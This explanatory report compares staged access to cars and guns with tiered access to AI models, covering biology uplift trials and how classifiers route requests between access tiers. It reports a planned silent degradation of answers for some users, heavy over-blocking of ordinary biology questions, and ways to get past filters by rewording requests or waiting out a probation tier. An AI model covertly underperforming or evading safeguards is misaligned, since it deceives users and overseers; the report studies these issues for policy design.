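The federal Gun Control Act of 1968 lets licensed dealers sell rifles and shotguns to people aged 18 or over, but handguns only to those aged 21 or over. Several states have raised the age for other guns to 21. Among staged or age-based gun rules, these higher purchase ages have the best evidence behind them.

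### RAND's ratings

RAND, a US research organization, has reviewed studies of gun laws since 2016. The fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition (RAND, 2026). The reviewers rate the evidence for each policy's effect on each outcome as inconclusive, limited, moderate or supportive. In the 2020 edition, a moderate rating meant that at least two studies supported a conclusion and none contradicted it (The Trace, 2020). Supportive, the top rating, requires several good studies that find an effect in the same direction.

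The ratings below come from *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), except the one for permits and mass shootings, which RAND had also given in its previous edition. The evidence in every row points toward fewer deaths or attacks.

| Policy | Outcome | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to purchase | Homicide, total and with guns | Limited |
| Permit to purchase | Mass shootings | Limited |
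| Minimum purchase age above the federal one | Gun suicide among young people | Supportive |
| Minimum purchase age above the federal one | Suicide by any method among young adults | Limited |
| Extreme risk protection order | Suicide, total and with guns | Limited |
| Gun ban for people under a domestic violence restraining order | Homicide of partners, total and with guns | Moderate |

RAND has raised its rating of the evidence that a minimum purchase age of 21 reduces youth suicide. *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence as limited, and *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) rated it as moderate. The Trace (2024) reported that the rating had since risen to supportive.

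That top rating is for gun suicides only. The rating for suicide by any method is weaker, so some young people may have used another method instead. A higher purchase age may also postpone some deaths past 21, much as graduated licensing may have moved some crashes to age 18, and a study limited to young people would miss those deaths. Nor does a purchase age stop a teenager from picking up a parent's gun. Safe-storage laws address that directly, and RAND gives them its top rating for reducing gun suicides, accidental shootings and gun homicides among children and adolescents.

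Rosanna Smart, who oversees the review, told The Trace that a rating of limited or inconclusive evidence "does not by any stretch of the imagination mean" that a law is ineffective. Daniel Webster, a gun policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called the 2020 edition a great resource but objected to some of the ratings and to the way RAND grouped laws that might have different effects. Webster co-wrote several of the permit studies below, so he is hardly a neutral judge of the ratings. But his complaint about grouping is reasonable, because a permit that requires fingerprints and a visit to the police could well do more than one that requires neither.

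### Connecticut's adoption and Missouri's repeal

Much of the evidence on permits comes from Connecticut, which began requiring handgun permits in 1995, and Missouri, which repealed its permit law in 2007. Missouri had required people to apply in person at the sheriff's office since 1921.

Researchers often use a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened if a state had not changed its law. The control is a weighted average of other states, with the weights chosen so that its death rates before the change resemble those of the state being studied. If the two sets of death rates diverge after the change, the difference is the estimated effect of the law.

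McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues applied this method to data from 1985 to 2017 in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*. The table compares their results with earlier estimates that Connecticut Public reported in 2019 for homicide and in 2015 for suicide.

| Change after the law changed | Earlier estimate | McCourt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
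| Connecticut, gun homicide | 40% lower | 27.8% lower |
| Connecticut, gun suicide | 15.4% lower | 23.2% to 40.5% lower |
| Missouri, gun homicide | 17% to 27% higher | 47.3% higher |
| Missouri, gun suicide | 16.1% higher | 23.5% higher |

Every estimate is in the direction expected if permit laws work, but the sizes differ a lot, even for the same state. The studies cover different years, and the choice of method also affects the results. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review, reports that the researchers who estimated the 40 percent drop for Connecticut found a smaller one when they used a simpler before-and-after comparison with other states.

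The 47.3 percent estimate for Missouri is probably too high. McCourt and colleagues also estimated that homicides without a gun rose by 18.1 percent after the repeal, and it is hard to see how a handgun permit could affect stabbings. Something else was probably making Missouri more violent. If it also raised gun homicides by 18.1 percent, the increase due to the repeal would be about 25 percent, which is within the earlier range. This correction is rough, but it suggests that the lower estimates for Missouri are better.

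Doucette and colleagues estimated that hospital admissions for nonfatal gun injuries fell by 32.3 percent in Maryland after it adopted handgun licensing in 2013, and rose by 35.7 percent in Missouri after it repealed its permit requirement. They found no clear change in Michigan, which had kept the permit for private sales and dropped it only for purchases from licensed dealers, who still had to run the federal check. Permits may reduce injuries mainly by covering private sales, where there might otherwise be no check at all, but four years of data from one state are too little to confirm this.

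### Permits compared with background checks alone

Siegel asked whether the permit itself matters, or whether checking every buyer is enough. The study covers 48 states from 1976 to 2022 (2,256 state-years), leaving out New Hampshire and Vermont because too much of their data was missing. During that period, 12 states began to require a background check at the point of sale for all guns, including those sold privately, but did not require a permit. Seven began to require a permit for all guns.

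Siegel then compared the change in each state's homicide rate after its law changed with the change elsewhere over the same years. He adjusted for poverty, unemployment, other crime, imprisonment, alcohol consumption, the racial makeup of the population and three other kinds of gun law. He counted each law as in force from the second year after its enactment, to give it time to work.

Permit laws were associated with an 18.3 percent lower gun homicide rate (95 percent confidence interval, 1.9 to 32.0 percent lower) and a 15.4 percent lower total homicide rate. In states that required only a background check, the gun homicide rate was 3.7 percent higher, but the interval ran from 5.3 percent lower to 13.6 percent higher, so there was no clear effect.

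Each figure compares having one of the laws with having neither. Siegel did not directly compare permit states with check-only states, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. So although the study suggests that permits are the better policy, it does not show that gun homicide is 18 percent lower with permits than with checks alone.

Other research supports the distinction. McCourt and colleagues found no consistent link between deaths and the wider background checks that Maryland and Pennsylvania introduced. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* concludes that extending checks to private sales, as states now do it, is not enough on its own to reduce gun homicide significantly. Siegel cites a study of urban counties that found gun homicide was 11 percent lower with permit laws and 10 percent higher with checks alone. Nobody has a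 good explanation for why checks would increase homicide, so the second figure may reflect other differences between the places that adopted them and those that didn't.

### People aged 15 to 24

Permits might be expected to matter most for young people, since many of them are trying to get their first gun. Two recent studies looked at this age group. *Firearm Purchaser Licensing Laws and Firearm Deaths Among Adolescents and Emerging Adults* (2024) found significantly higher rates of gun homicide and gun suicide at ages 15 to 24 after the repeal of licensing laws, and significantly lower rates after their adoption.

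Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths*, split people aged 15 to 24 into ages 15 to 17, 18 to 20 and 21 to 24. They used synthetic controls and death records from 1990 to 2019 to study Connecticut and Maryland, which adopted licensing, and Missouri and Michigan, which repealed all or part of it. In Connecticut, gun homicide and gun suicide fell for the whole group and for most of the age bands. Gun suicides rose in every band after repeal, but the results for homicide were less consistent. Results for Maryland and Michigan were mixed overall.

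The mixed result in Maryland complicates the case for permits, because Doucette and colleagues found a large fall in hospital admissions there. The two studies measured different things, and the hospital data covered people of all ages but only three years after the law. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the details of a law and the politics around it affect how well it works. They may be right, but the same explanation could fit almost any policy with uneven results.

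### Few law changes and uncertain comparisons

Researchers have very few permit laws to study. As of 2024, only Connecticut and Maryland had adopted a handgun licensing law in the previous 30 years and kept it in force (Doucette et al., 2024). *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* (Murphy and Morral, 2026) explains that with so few states and so few changes in law, a study can easily miss a real effect, and a statistically significant estimate may overstate the effect. The large percentages reported for Connecticut, Maryland and Missouri are therefore likely to be too high.

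States also tend to pass related gun laws within a short time of each other, which makes it hard to tell which one worked. Siegel's seven permit states each had between 39 and 79 gun laws in 2022, while Missouri had one. The study adjusted for only three other kinds of gun law, so some of the apparent effect of permits may come from laws it did not adjust for.

Siegel also acknowledges that the cause could run the other way, since states with low or falling gun homicide may be more willing to pass permit laws. In half of the states that passed them, gun homicide had been changing at a moderately different rate from elsewhere just before the law. The published model has no separate trend for each state, so a state whose rate was already falling faster than the others' could appear to benefit from its law. Siegel is therefore too confident in replying that the method would not count a decline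 as an effect if it began before the law and continued at the same pace. Researchers who study graduated licensing also disagree about whether to include separate trends. Siegel's finding is better supported by the lack of a clear change in homicides without guns, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 14 percent.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of comparison states. In Missouri, hospital admissions for gun injuries rose from 1.54 per 100,000 people before the repeal to 1.73 afterwards, or about 13 percent. Doucette and colleagues estimate a 35.7 percent increase because their model predicts that the rate would have fallen to about 1.28 if the law had stayed in place. North Carolina has 74 percent of the weight in that prediction, so the estimate is wrong if gun injuries there fell for reasons that did not apply to Missouri.

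Researchers can test for this by pretending that each comparison state changed its law and running the same analysis again. When Doucette and colleagues did so, none of the comparison states showed as large a fall as Maryland or as large a rise as Missouri. This is fairly reassuring for Maryland, which they compared with 38 other states. It is weaker evidence for Missouri, which had only nine comparison states and so would have a one in ten chance of showing the largest rise even if the repeal had no effect. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* gives another reason for caution. Its synthetic Missouri matched the rate of non-firearm suicide among young adults until 2006, but in that year, one year before the repeal, the real rate was already higher.

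Adopting and repealing permit laws had opposite effects, which makes the case for permits more convincing than any one of these estimates does. A flaw that makes Connecticut's law look effective would not necessarily make Missouri's repeal look harmful. Permits probably reduce gun homicide, though by less than the largest estimates imply, and RAND's rating of the evidence as "limited" seems about right.

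Recent changes in state permit laws will allow more tests of their effects. Iowa repealed its permit law in 2021 and North Carolina in 2023, while Michigan restored its full requirement in 2024 and Delaware's began in 2025. Oregon's voters approved permits in 2022, but lawsuits delayed the measure for four years. The state's highest court upheld most of it on December 3, 2026, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court upholds most of Measure 114 gun law* (2026). *Oregon Supreme Court Upholds Most of Measure 114* (Madsen, 2026) reports that the court did not uphold the provision on gun safety classes.

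### Guns from neighboring states

A person refused a permit in one state can still get a gun from another. Ashworth and Kozinetz (2021), in *The mitigating effect of low firearm background check requirements on firearm homicides*, used data from 2014 to 2017 to measure how far counties in states with stricter rules on private sales were from the nearest state without them. The closer a county was to a state with looser rules, the higher its gun homicide rate tended to be. Border counties differ from others in many ways, so distance may not be the cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if people bring guns in from states with looser rules.

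This limits what one state can achieve, but it does not show that permits are useless. If guns come in from neighboring states, a permit law will save fewer lives than it would if those states had stricter laws, and studies of single states will measure that smaller benefit. Neighboring states may also benefit from the law. Murphy and Morral list a study in which gun homicide fell both in states that added gun laws and in the states next to them, and another in which strict laws were associated with fewer gun deaths, especially where neighboring states also had strict laws. If neighboring states do benefit, using them as the comparison group makes a law look less effective than it is.

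### Removal orders and suicide

Permits and age limits apply when someone buys a gun, but an extreme risk protection order can also apply to someone who already owns one. Police, family members and, in some states, others can ask a court for an order when they believe someone is about to hurt themselves or other people. If the judge agrees, the person has to give up any guns and can't buy more until the order ends. Connecticut passed the first such law in 1999, and Everytown's *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives* counts 22 states with one.

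States use these laws at very different rates. In 2024, the first year of their laws, Minnesota had 2.4 petitions per 100,000 people and Michigan had 3.9. Connecticut had the highest rate on Everytown's list, at 40.5 cases per 100,000. Smart told The Trace that variation between and within states made it very hard to say what would happen if another state passed such a law.

One way around the problem is to study the people named in the orders. *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* matched them to death records to find out who had died by suicide and how. From the known death rate for each method, the researchers estimated how many people had attempted suicide, and then how many would have died if they had still had their guns. By their estimate, the orders prevented one suicide for every 17 or 23 issued, depending on how likely a gun owner who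 attempts suicide is to use a gun. For the 2,850 people whose records mentioned a risk of suicide, the estimate was one for every 13 or 18.

Earlier estimates were that one suicide is prevented for every ten orders. *Updated Estimate of the Number of Extreme Risk Protection Orders Needed* (2024) notes that this figure depends critically on what researchers assume would have happened without the order. Even at one in 23, these orders look well targeted, because few safety measures prevent a death for every couple of dozen people affected. Most of the people who lose their guns would not have killed themselves, but they lose them only temporarily.

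A 2026 study in *JAMA Health Forum* compared four states that passed removal-order laws with eight that did not. Timothy Brown of UC Berkeley led the study, and Mark Kaplan of UCLA was a co-author (UCLA Luskin, 2026). The researchers concluded that the laws reduced gun suicides by an average of 3.79 per 100,000 people, according to Reduce the Risk's *UCLA Luskin* (2026), a notice on a California government website. That comes to about 675 suicides prevented across the four states in the year the laws passed and the year after. Suicides by other means did not change (Reduce the Risk, *Weill Cornell Medicine*, 2026), so people do not seem to have switched methods.

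The size of that effect is hard to believe. The US had about 8 gun suicides per 100,000 people in 2021, so a fall of 3.79 would be nearly half the national rate. If it takes 17 to 23 orders to prevent one suicide, preventing 3.79 would take roughly 64 to 87 orders per 100,000 people, well above even Connecticut's rate. The laws may also work without an order, for instance if the threat of court persuades someone to hand their guns to a relative, but that would have to happen very often to explain the difference. A fall in gun suicides is believable, and the finding on other methods is useful, but the true effect is probably much smaller.

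*Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners* gives a more modest estimate of 4.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 handgun owners, based on records on more than 38 million registered voters in California from 2004 to 2021. The reduction across the whole population would be far smaller, because most people don't own a handgun. The confidence interval runs from 9.7 fewer suicides to 1.25 more, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

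### Removal and homicide

Nobody has shown that removal orders reduce homicide. When RAND updated its ratings in 2024, it found too little research to say with confidence whether they reduce gun homicides or mass shootings. A study of the two oldest laws, described in the review of synthetic control methods, found that gun homicide fell after Connecticut's law and rose after Indiana's. The orders may still stop some killings. But a person planning to hurt someone else has more reason to hide a gun or get another than a person in a suicidal crisis whose family has asked for help, and it is harder to predict who will kill.

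In domestic violence cases, the victim can often name the person who is dangerous. RAND finds moderate evidence that banning people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns reduces killings of partners. Napoletano reports that the evidence is stronger when the law also requires them to surrender the guns they already have. Without that requirement, they may keep those guns despite the ban.

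But laws requiring people to surrender guns have shown little effect on overall homicide. RAND rated the evidence on these laws inconclusive in 2020. Siegel's analysis found gun homicide 1.9 percent lower under laws that require people barred from owning guns to give them up, with an interval from 11.1 percent lower to 8.2 percent higher. Homicides without guns were 8.4 percent lower, a statistically significant difference. Taking guns away is unlikely to prevent stabbings and leave shootings unchanged, so the states with these laws probably differ in some way the analysis did not account for.

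The effect on partner killings could also be real but too small to show up in a state's total. Siegel, like most researchers in this field, recorded only whether a state had the law, so a state where police collect the guns counts the same as one that sends a letter and trusts the owner to comply.

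## Which lessons from cars and guns carry over to AI

Graduated licensing has reduced crashes among the youngest drivers, and gun permits have probably reduced homicides. Concluding from this that staged access to AI would also reduce harm is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of such arguments, in which two things are alike in some known ways, one has a further feature, and so the other plausibly has it too. Here the further feature is that staging access reduces harm.

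An argument from analogy never guarantees its conclusion, and counting resemblances is a poor way to judge it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have living creatures because they circle the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and some have moons. The resemblances were real, but Reid had no evidence that they were what made Earth habitable. A driving license and an AI access tier can both involve an application, an age limit and the threat of withdrawal. These similarities are weak evidence that licensing would work for AI unless the conditions that made it work for driving are also present. They may not be, because driving and AI differ in where harm comes from, what people learn from practice, how much damage one person can do, how easily people can copy what they are given, and how much the authority can see.

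### Where the harm comes from

New drivers crash mainly from inexperience and rarely on purpose. States use gun permits to keep weapons from people likely to shoot someone on purpose, and removal orders to take guns from people in a crisis that may pass. People can cause harm with AI in all three ways. A TIME article proposing qualifications for AI users recommends training for well-meaning people, such as a lawyer who relies on ChatGPT for a brief, and vetting to keep out stalkers and impersonators. A delay before approval might also stop someone acting on impulse, though not someone who has been planning an attack for months.

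Since skill makes an attacker more dangerous, keeping beginners away from an AI capability prevents deliberate harm only if the AI would have given them the skill they lack. Researchers call this gain in skill "uplift", and much of the evidence on it comes from biology.

### How much AI helps beginners in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal lab experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and the internet and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed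 the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely.

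The trial was less informative than its size suggests because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rate, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 77 experts and people with strong forecasting records, who also overestimated completion rates, predicting 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

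In an account published by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's organizers says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result. That was a reasonable response to evidence about mid-2025 models. But companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and there are good reasons to think today's models would help more.

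*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes some of those reasons, which researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND found by reviewing the trial participants' chats and lab notebooks. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as choosing the right ones, but many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong combination. Only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 of those (41 percent) succeeded. Those 29 may have been the most able participants, so others might not have done as well with correct advice. Still, many people failed at a step that needs no manual skill, and the AI models had often given them bad advice. The paper reports that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written questions.

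Beginners already gain a lot from AI when the work is entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Even with AI, novices were wrong most of the time. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so people who learn to use them better could gain more. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

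Nobody appears to have published a later trial of beginners in a physical laboratory. In the newest study of novices, from Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a small number of people planned on paper how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a rival model. Reflection says the study was not statistically significant. Because both groups had AI, it could show only whether Beam added to the risk from a model that people could already use.

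None of this settles whom a provider should restrict now. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety classifiers, so they measured what the capability adds rather than what a restriction would prevent. They studied only beginners, and they caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents also let experts test far more designs. If trained biologists gain the most, a tier that admits people for their competence will give the most help to those who could do the most damage with it.

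### What people learn from practice

As learner drivers get better at braking and spotting hazards, they usually become less likely to hurt anyone. Someone who practices growing viruses or breaking into computers also learns to avoid accidents, such as infecting themselves or crashing a client's servers, but the practice doesn't make them less willing to attack someone. If the early stages of an AI scheme teach beginners the basics, they will also teach a few people who want to do harm.

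How much this matters depends on how hard the basics are to learn. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that many people overestimate how much protection lab inexperience provides. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and keeping samples sterile, in days with supervision or weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to run a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and only learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They contend that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. Their estimates are based on experience, and the 2025 trial supports them only in part. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, but very few people in either group completed the core tasks in eight weeks.

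The difference in learning weakens the analogy less than it might seem, because the evidence on graduated licensing is stronger for limits on night driving and passengers than for required practice. An AI tier that only keeps people away from a capability resembles those limits.

A probation period is harder to copy. Bad drivers usually can't hide their bad driving for long, so a clean record helps predict how someone will drive next year. But a patient attacker can send harmless requests for a year until the next tier opens.

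### Rare and very large harms

A single driver can kill only a limited number of people, and fatal crashes are common enough for their rate to be measured. If a rule keeps a fifth of dangerous drivers off the road, deaths from dangerous driving should fall by roughly a fifth. Most AI-assisted fraud and hacking probably follows the same pattern, but an engineered epidemic would not, because one person could cause far more deaths.

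Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model. Ninety-nine would each do one unit of harm, and one would do 10,000. A scheme that stops 95 of the 99 but misses the most dangerous person prevents 95 percent of the cases but less than 1 percent of the harm. It may well miss that person, because someone able to do so much damage is likely to be better than average at getting past the checks.

We also couldn't easily tell whether such a scheme was working. If it halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of going ten years without one would be about 90 percent with the scheme and 82 percent without it, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence either way. Researchers could study graduated driver licensing only because they had thousands of deaths to compare.

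For AI, researchers have to test the parts separately, by measuring uplift or trying to break the safeguards. METR's account suggests running randomized trials about every six months, with companies tightening safeguards if a trial shows they need to. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, so money is not the main obstacle. But the plan works only if a few months of higher risk are tolerable and the company can reverse its decision. Neither condition holds for a model that anyone can download and whose misuse could be catastrophic.

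A weak safeguard can also be worth having if it makes a rare disaster less likely. Cutting the yearly chance of an event that would kill a million people from 2 percent to 1 percent saves 10,000 lives a year on average. This argument is strong if the percentages are roughly right, but nobody knows them, and a large enough guess would justify almost any restriction.

### Copies

Someone who receives an answer from an AI model can share it with any number of people and still have it, whereas selling a gun or lending a car does not create another one. One mistaken approval can therefore benefit many people the provider never checked. The same is true of model files and may become true of tools that their developers never release.

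*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild specialized biology tools from published descriptions. Each agent had the training data, 12 hours on a single graphics processor, no internet access, and either the paper or just its abstract. One target was a molecular design tool whose code is not public. All four agents came within about 2 percent of its score on the main measure or beat it, even when given only the abstract, at an average cost of less than $13 per attempt. No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool in the study, and one looked up known protein structures instead of generating new ones.

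Outsiders might struggle to find the training data, and a tool can match another on one measure without being as good overall. The agents may also have remembered the public code of the other two tools. Even so, a developer that restricts a simple tool but publishes how it works may not be restricting much. One of the successful agents ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Open-weight models can also answer questions that a hosted model refuses. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused an ordinary question about preparing clinical samples, while an expert rated the best answers from open-weight models at 85 percent.

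### What the provider can see

Providers of hosted AI models have a large advantage over licensing offices because they can check a user's permission at every request and withdraw it with immediate effect. A driving examiner watches a driver for less than an hour, and after that the state depends on crash reports and on police, who often miss suspended drivers even at checkpoints.

A provider can also respond more flexibly than a court or a licensing office. Wybitul suggests that when a classifier is unsure about a request, the provider could allow the answer but keep more detailed records and review it more closely. Basic identity checks would cost under $2 per user. Wybitul expects them to help mainly by deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators. That trail is modestly useful after a burst of fraud, because catching the culprit prevents the next one, but it would be of very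 little use after an epidemic.

A provider can see every request made to its own model, but not what happens in the user's laboratory or what the user asks another company's model. Unlike a driving license, which doesn't record every journey, the provider's records are also a danger because they tie names to questions about illness, politics or unpublished research. Wybitul warns of both surveillance and leaks.

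### The best case on each side

The analogy looks strongest if most harm comes from careless people and opportunists, because a small obstacle can be enough to stop someone who isn't very determined. Graduated licensing and gun permits helped despite imperfect compliance, and suspension seems to reduce crashes even though most suspended drivers keep driving. Hosted models also resemble a car with an ignition interlock more than a car with a licensed driver, because the restriction is built in. Interlocks worked well while they were installed. Where a provider already refuses everyone, supporters of a tier for vetted users need to show only that the vetting would keep added misuse low.

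The case against is strongest if a few skilled, patient people could do most of the damage. The driving evidence is almost entirely about teenagers who did not want to crash, so we can learn very little from it about people who study the rules to get around them. Gun permits do deal with dangerous people, but each illegal buyer still has to find a gun, whereas one person who gets an AI answer or a model file can share it with everyone else. States could also correct early mistakes in graduated licensing. They tried different rules, researchers counted the crashes, and legislators could change a night limit that didn't work. With AI, an engineered epidemic might be the first clear sign that the vetting was too weak.

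## How one AI model is served at several levels of permission

A provider that serves one hosted model at several access tiers must apply the right limits to each request. Suppose a molecular biologist with an ordinary account asks Claude Fable 5 to redesign a protein to bind to a receptor on tumor cells. Fable 5 could help, but Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers instead.

### From request to answer

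The provider uses the account credentials sent with each request to look up the access tier. Approval for a higher tier may not be enough to change the answer. In Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, the extra permissions stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular employees or projects and the user enables them for the request. A vetted professional who forgets to enable them gets the ordinary safeguards. This precaution makes sense because a company may use the same account to test its own defenses and to run a customer service bot, and approving the company shouldn't give every customer help with hacking.

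The biologist has no extra permissions, so all of Fable 5's classifiers apply. They check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A paper that the biologist attached could therefore trigger a block even if the typed question would not. Here the question itself triggers one, because molecular design is a restricted subject.

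In Anthropic's apps, the system then sends the request to Opus 5, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same classifier again because the original question is still in the conversation. Users who would rather rephrase the question can turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses instead. Developers who build Claude into their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

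If the request had passed, the classifiers would have kept checking while Fable 5 wrote its answer, and they could have stopped the answer partway through. Checking the output catches dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. Opus 5 has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

Anthropic also analyzes past traffic for patterns that no single request would reveal. It has relaxed its original rule of keeping all of Fable 5's traffic for 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible business customers can use the model with no retention until a new system lets them keep the records in their own cloud storage. Under that system, the customer's own staff do any human review by default. This protects trade secrets, but employees may have to investigate their own colleagues for misuse.

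### One model under two names

The biologist's best route to a fuller answer is Mythos, the less restricted version of the same model. Besides the version for computer security, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one for selected biologists. Its biology and chemistry classifiers would be off but its cybersecurity ones would stay on, so a vetted virologist would get no extra help breaking into computers. This is an advantage over a single ladder of tiers, which would give anyone trusted with one dangerous subject access to them all.

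Anthropic has kept the arrangement through two upgrades. The current versions, released on November 9, are one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Fable 5 also falls back to a weaker model for some technical work on building frontier AI models and when classifiers detect distillation, which means training another model on its answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic originally planned to restrict the work on frontier models without telling the user. According to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), Fable 5 would have kept answering but given less effective help, in an estimated 0.03 percent of traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company switched to a visible fallback after a backlash.

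Hiding a restriction makes it harder for an attacker to work out what triggers it, but honest users can't tell whether a poor answer is the best the model can do. Hidden limits also undermine staged access, since people who don't know they have hit a limit won't apply to have it lifted.

### The safety margin

After bringing Fable 5 back in July, Anthropic published the four groups into which its classifiers sort requests about computer security.

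| Group | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
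| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The safety margin is the set of requests that Anthropic blocks even though they are probably harmless, because a few dangerous requests may look just like them. It includes much of the low-risk group and some of the benign group. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

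To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and the provider blocks everything above a chosen threshold. Users send 100,000 honest requests and 100 harmful ones.

| Blocking threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| 50 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
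| 20 | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 900 more honest ones, or 45 honest requests for each harmful one stopped. Lowering it from 50 to 20 stops only 8 more harmful requests and blocks another 4,000 honest ones, or 500 for each. The ratio rises because the remaining harmful requests look increasingly like honest ones.

Whether it is worth blocking honest questions to stop a harmful request depends on the harm. Blocking 500 honest questions would be foolish if it stopped one phishing email, but could well be justified if it stopped one step toward an engineered pathogen. It is easier to justify if those 500 questions still get a decent answer from a weaker model, which is the main argument for falling back to one instead of refusing.

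The same arithmetic gives a provider a reason to set a higher threshold for vetted users. If vetting leaves only 2 harmful requests for every 100,000 honest ones, lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 would block 25,000 honest requests for each harmful one stopped. This reasoning assumes that wrongdoers who pass vetting are no better than others at disguising requests and could do no more damage, but either assumption could be wrong.

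Block rates per request also overstate how well a classifier works, because people can try again. If a filter blocks 90 percent of harmful requests and someone words the same request in ten ways, the chance that at least one version gets through is about 65 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. With a filter that blocks 98 percent, the chance is about 18 percent. Providers therefore have to watch for repeated blocks on one account as well as judge each request.

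### What the filters cost honest users

When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. They affected some users much more than others, because the company had deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. Understanding AI judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example.

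Anthropic started with a broad filter so it could release the model sooner. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. On August 7 the company announced a revision that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests.

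Anthropic trains the biology classifier from a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks on questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so the revision doesn't help the biologist with the protein. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

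Anthropic's announcement reports an 85 percent cut in fallbacks, but it doesn't give the number of mistaken blocks before or after the change, or the share of harmful requests that each version missed. Anthropic reports only that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Ordinary users probably do benefit, since the old filter blocked so many plainly harmless requests, but nobody outside the company can tell from these figures whether the change reduced safety.

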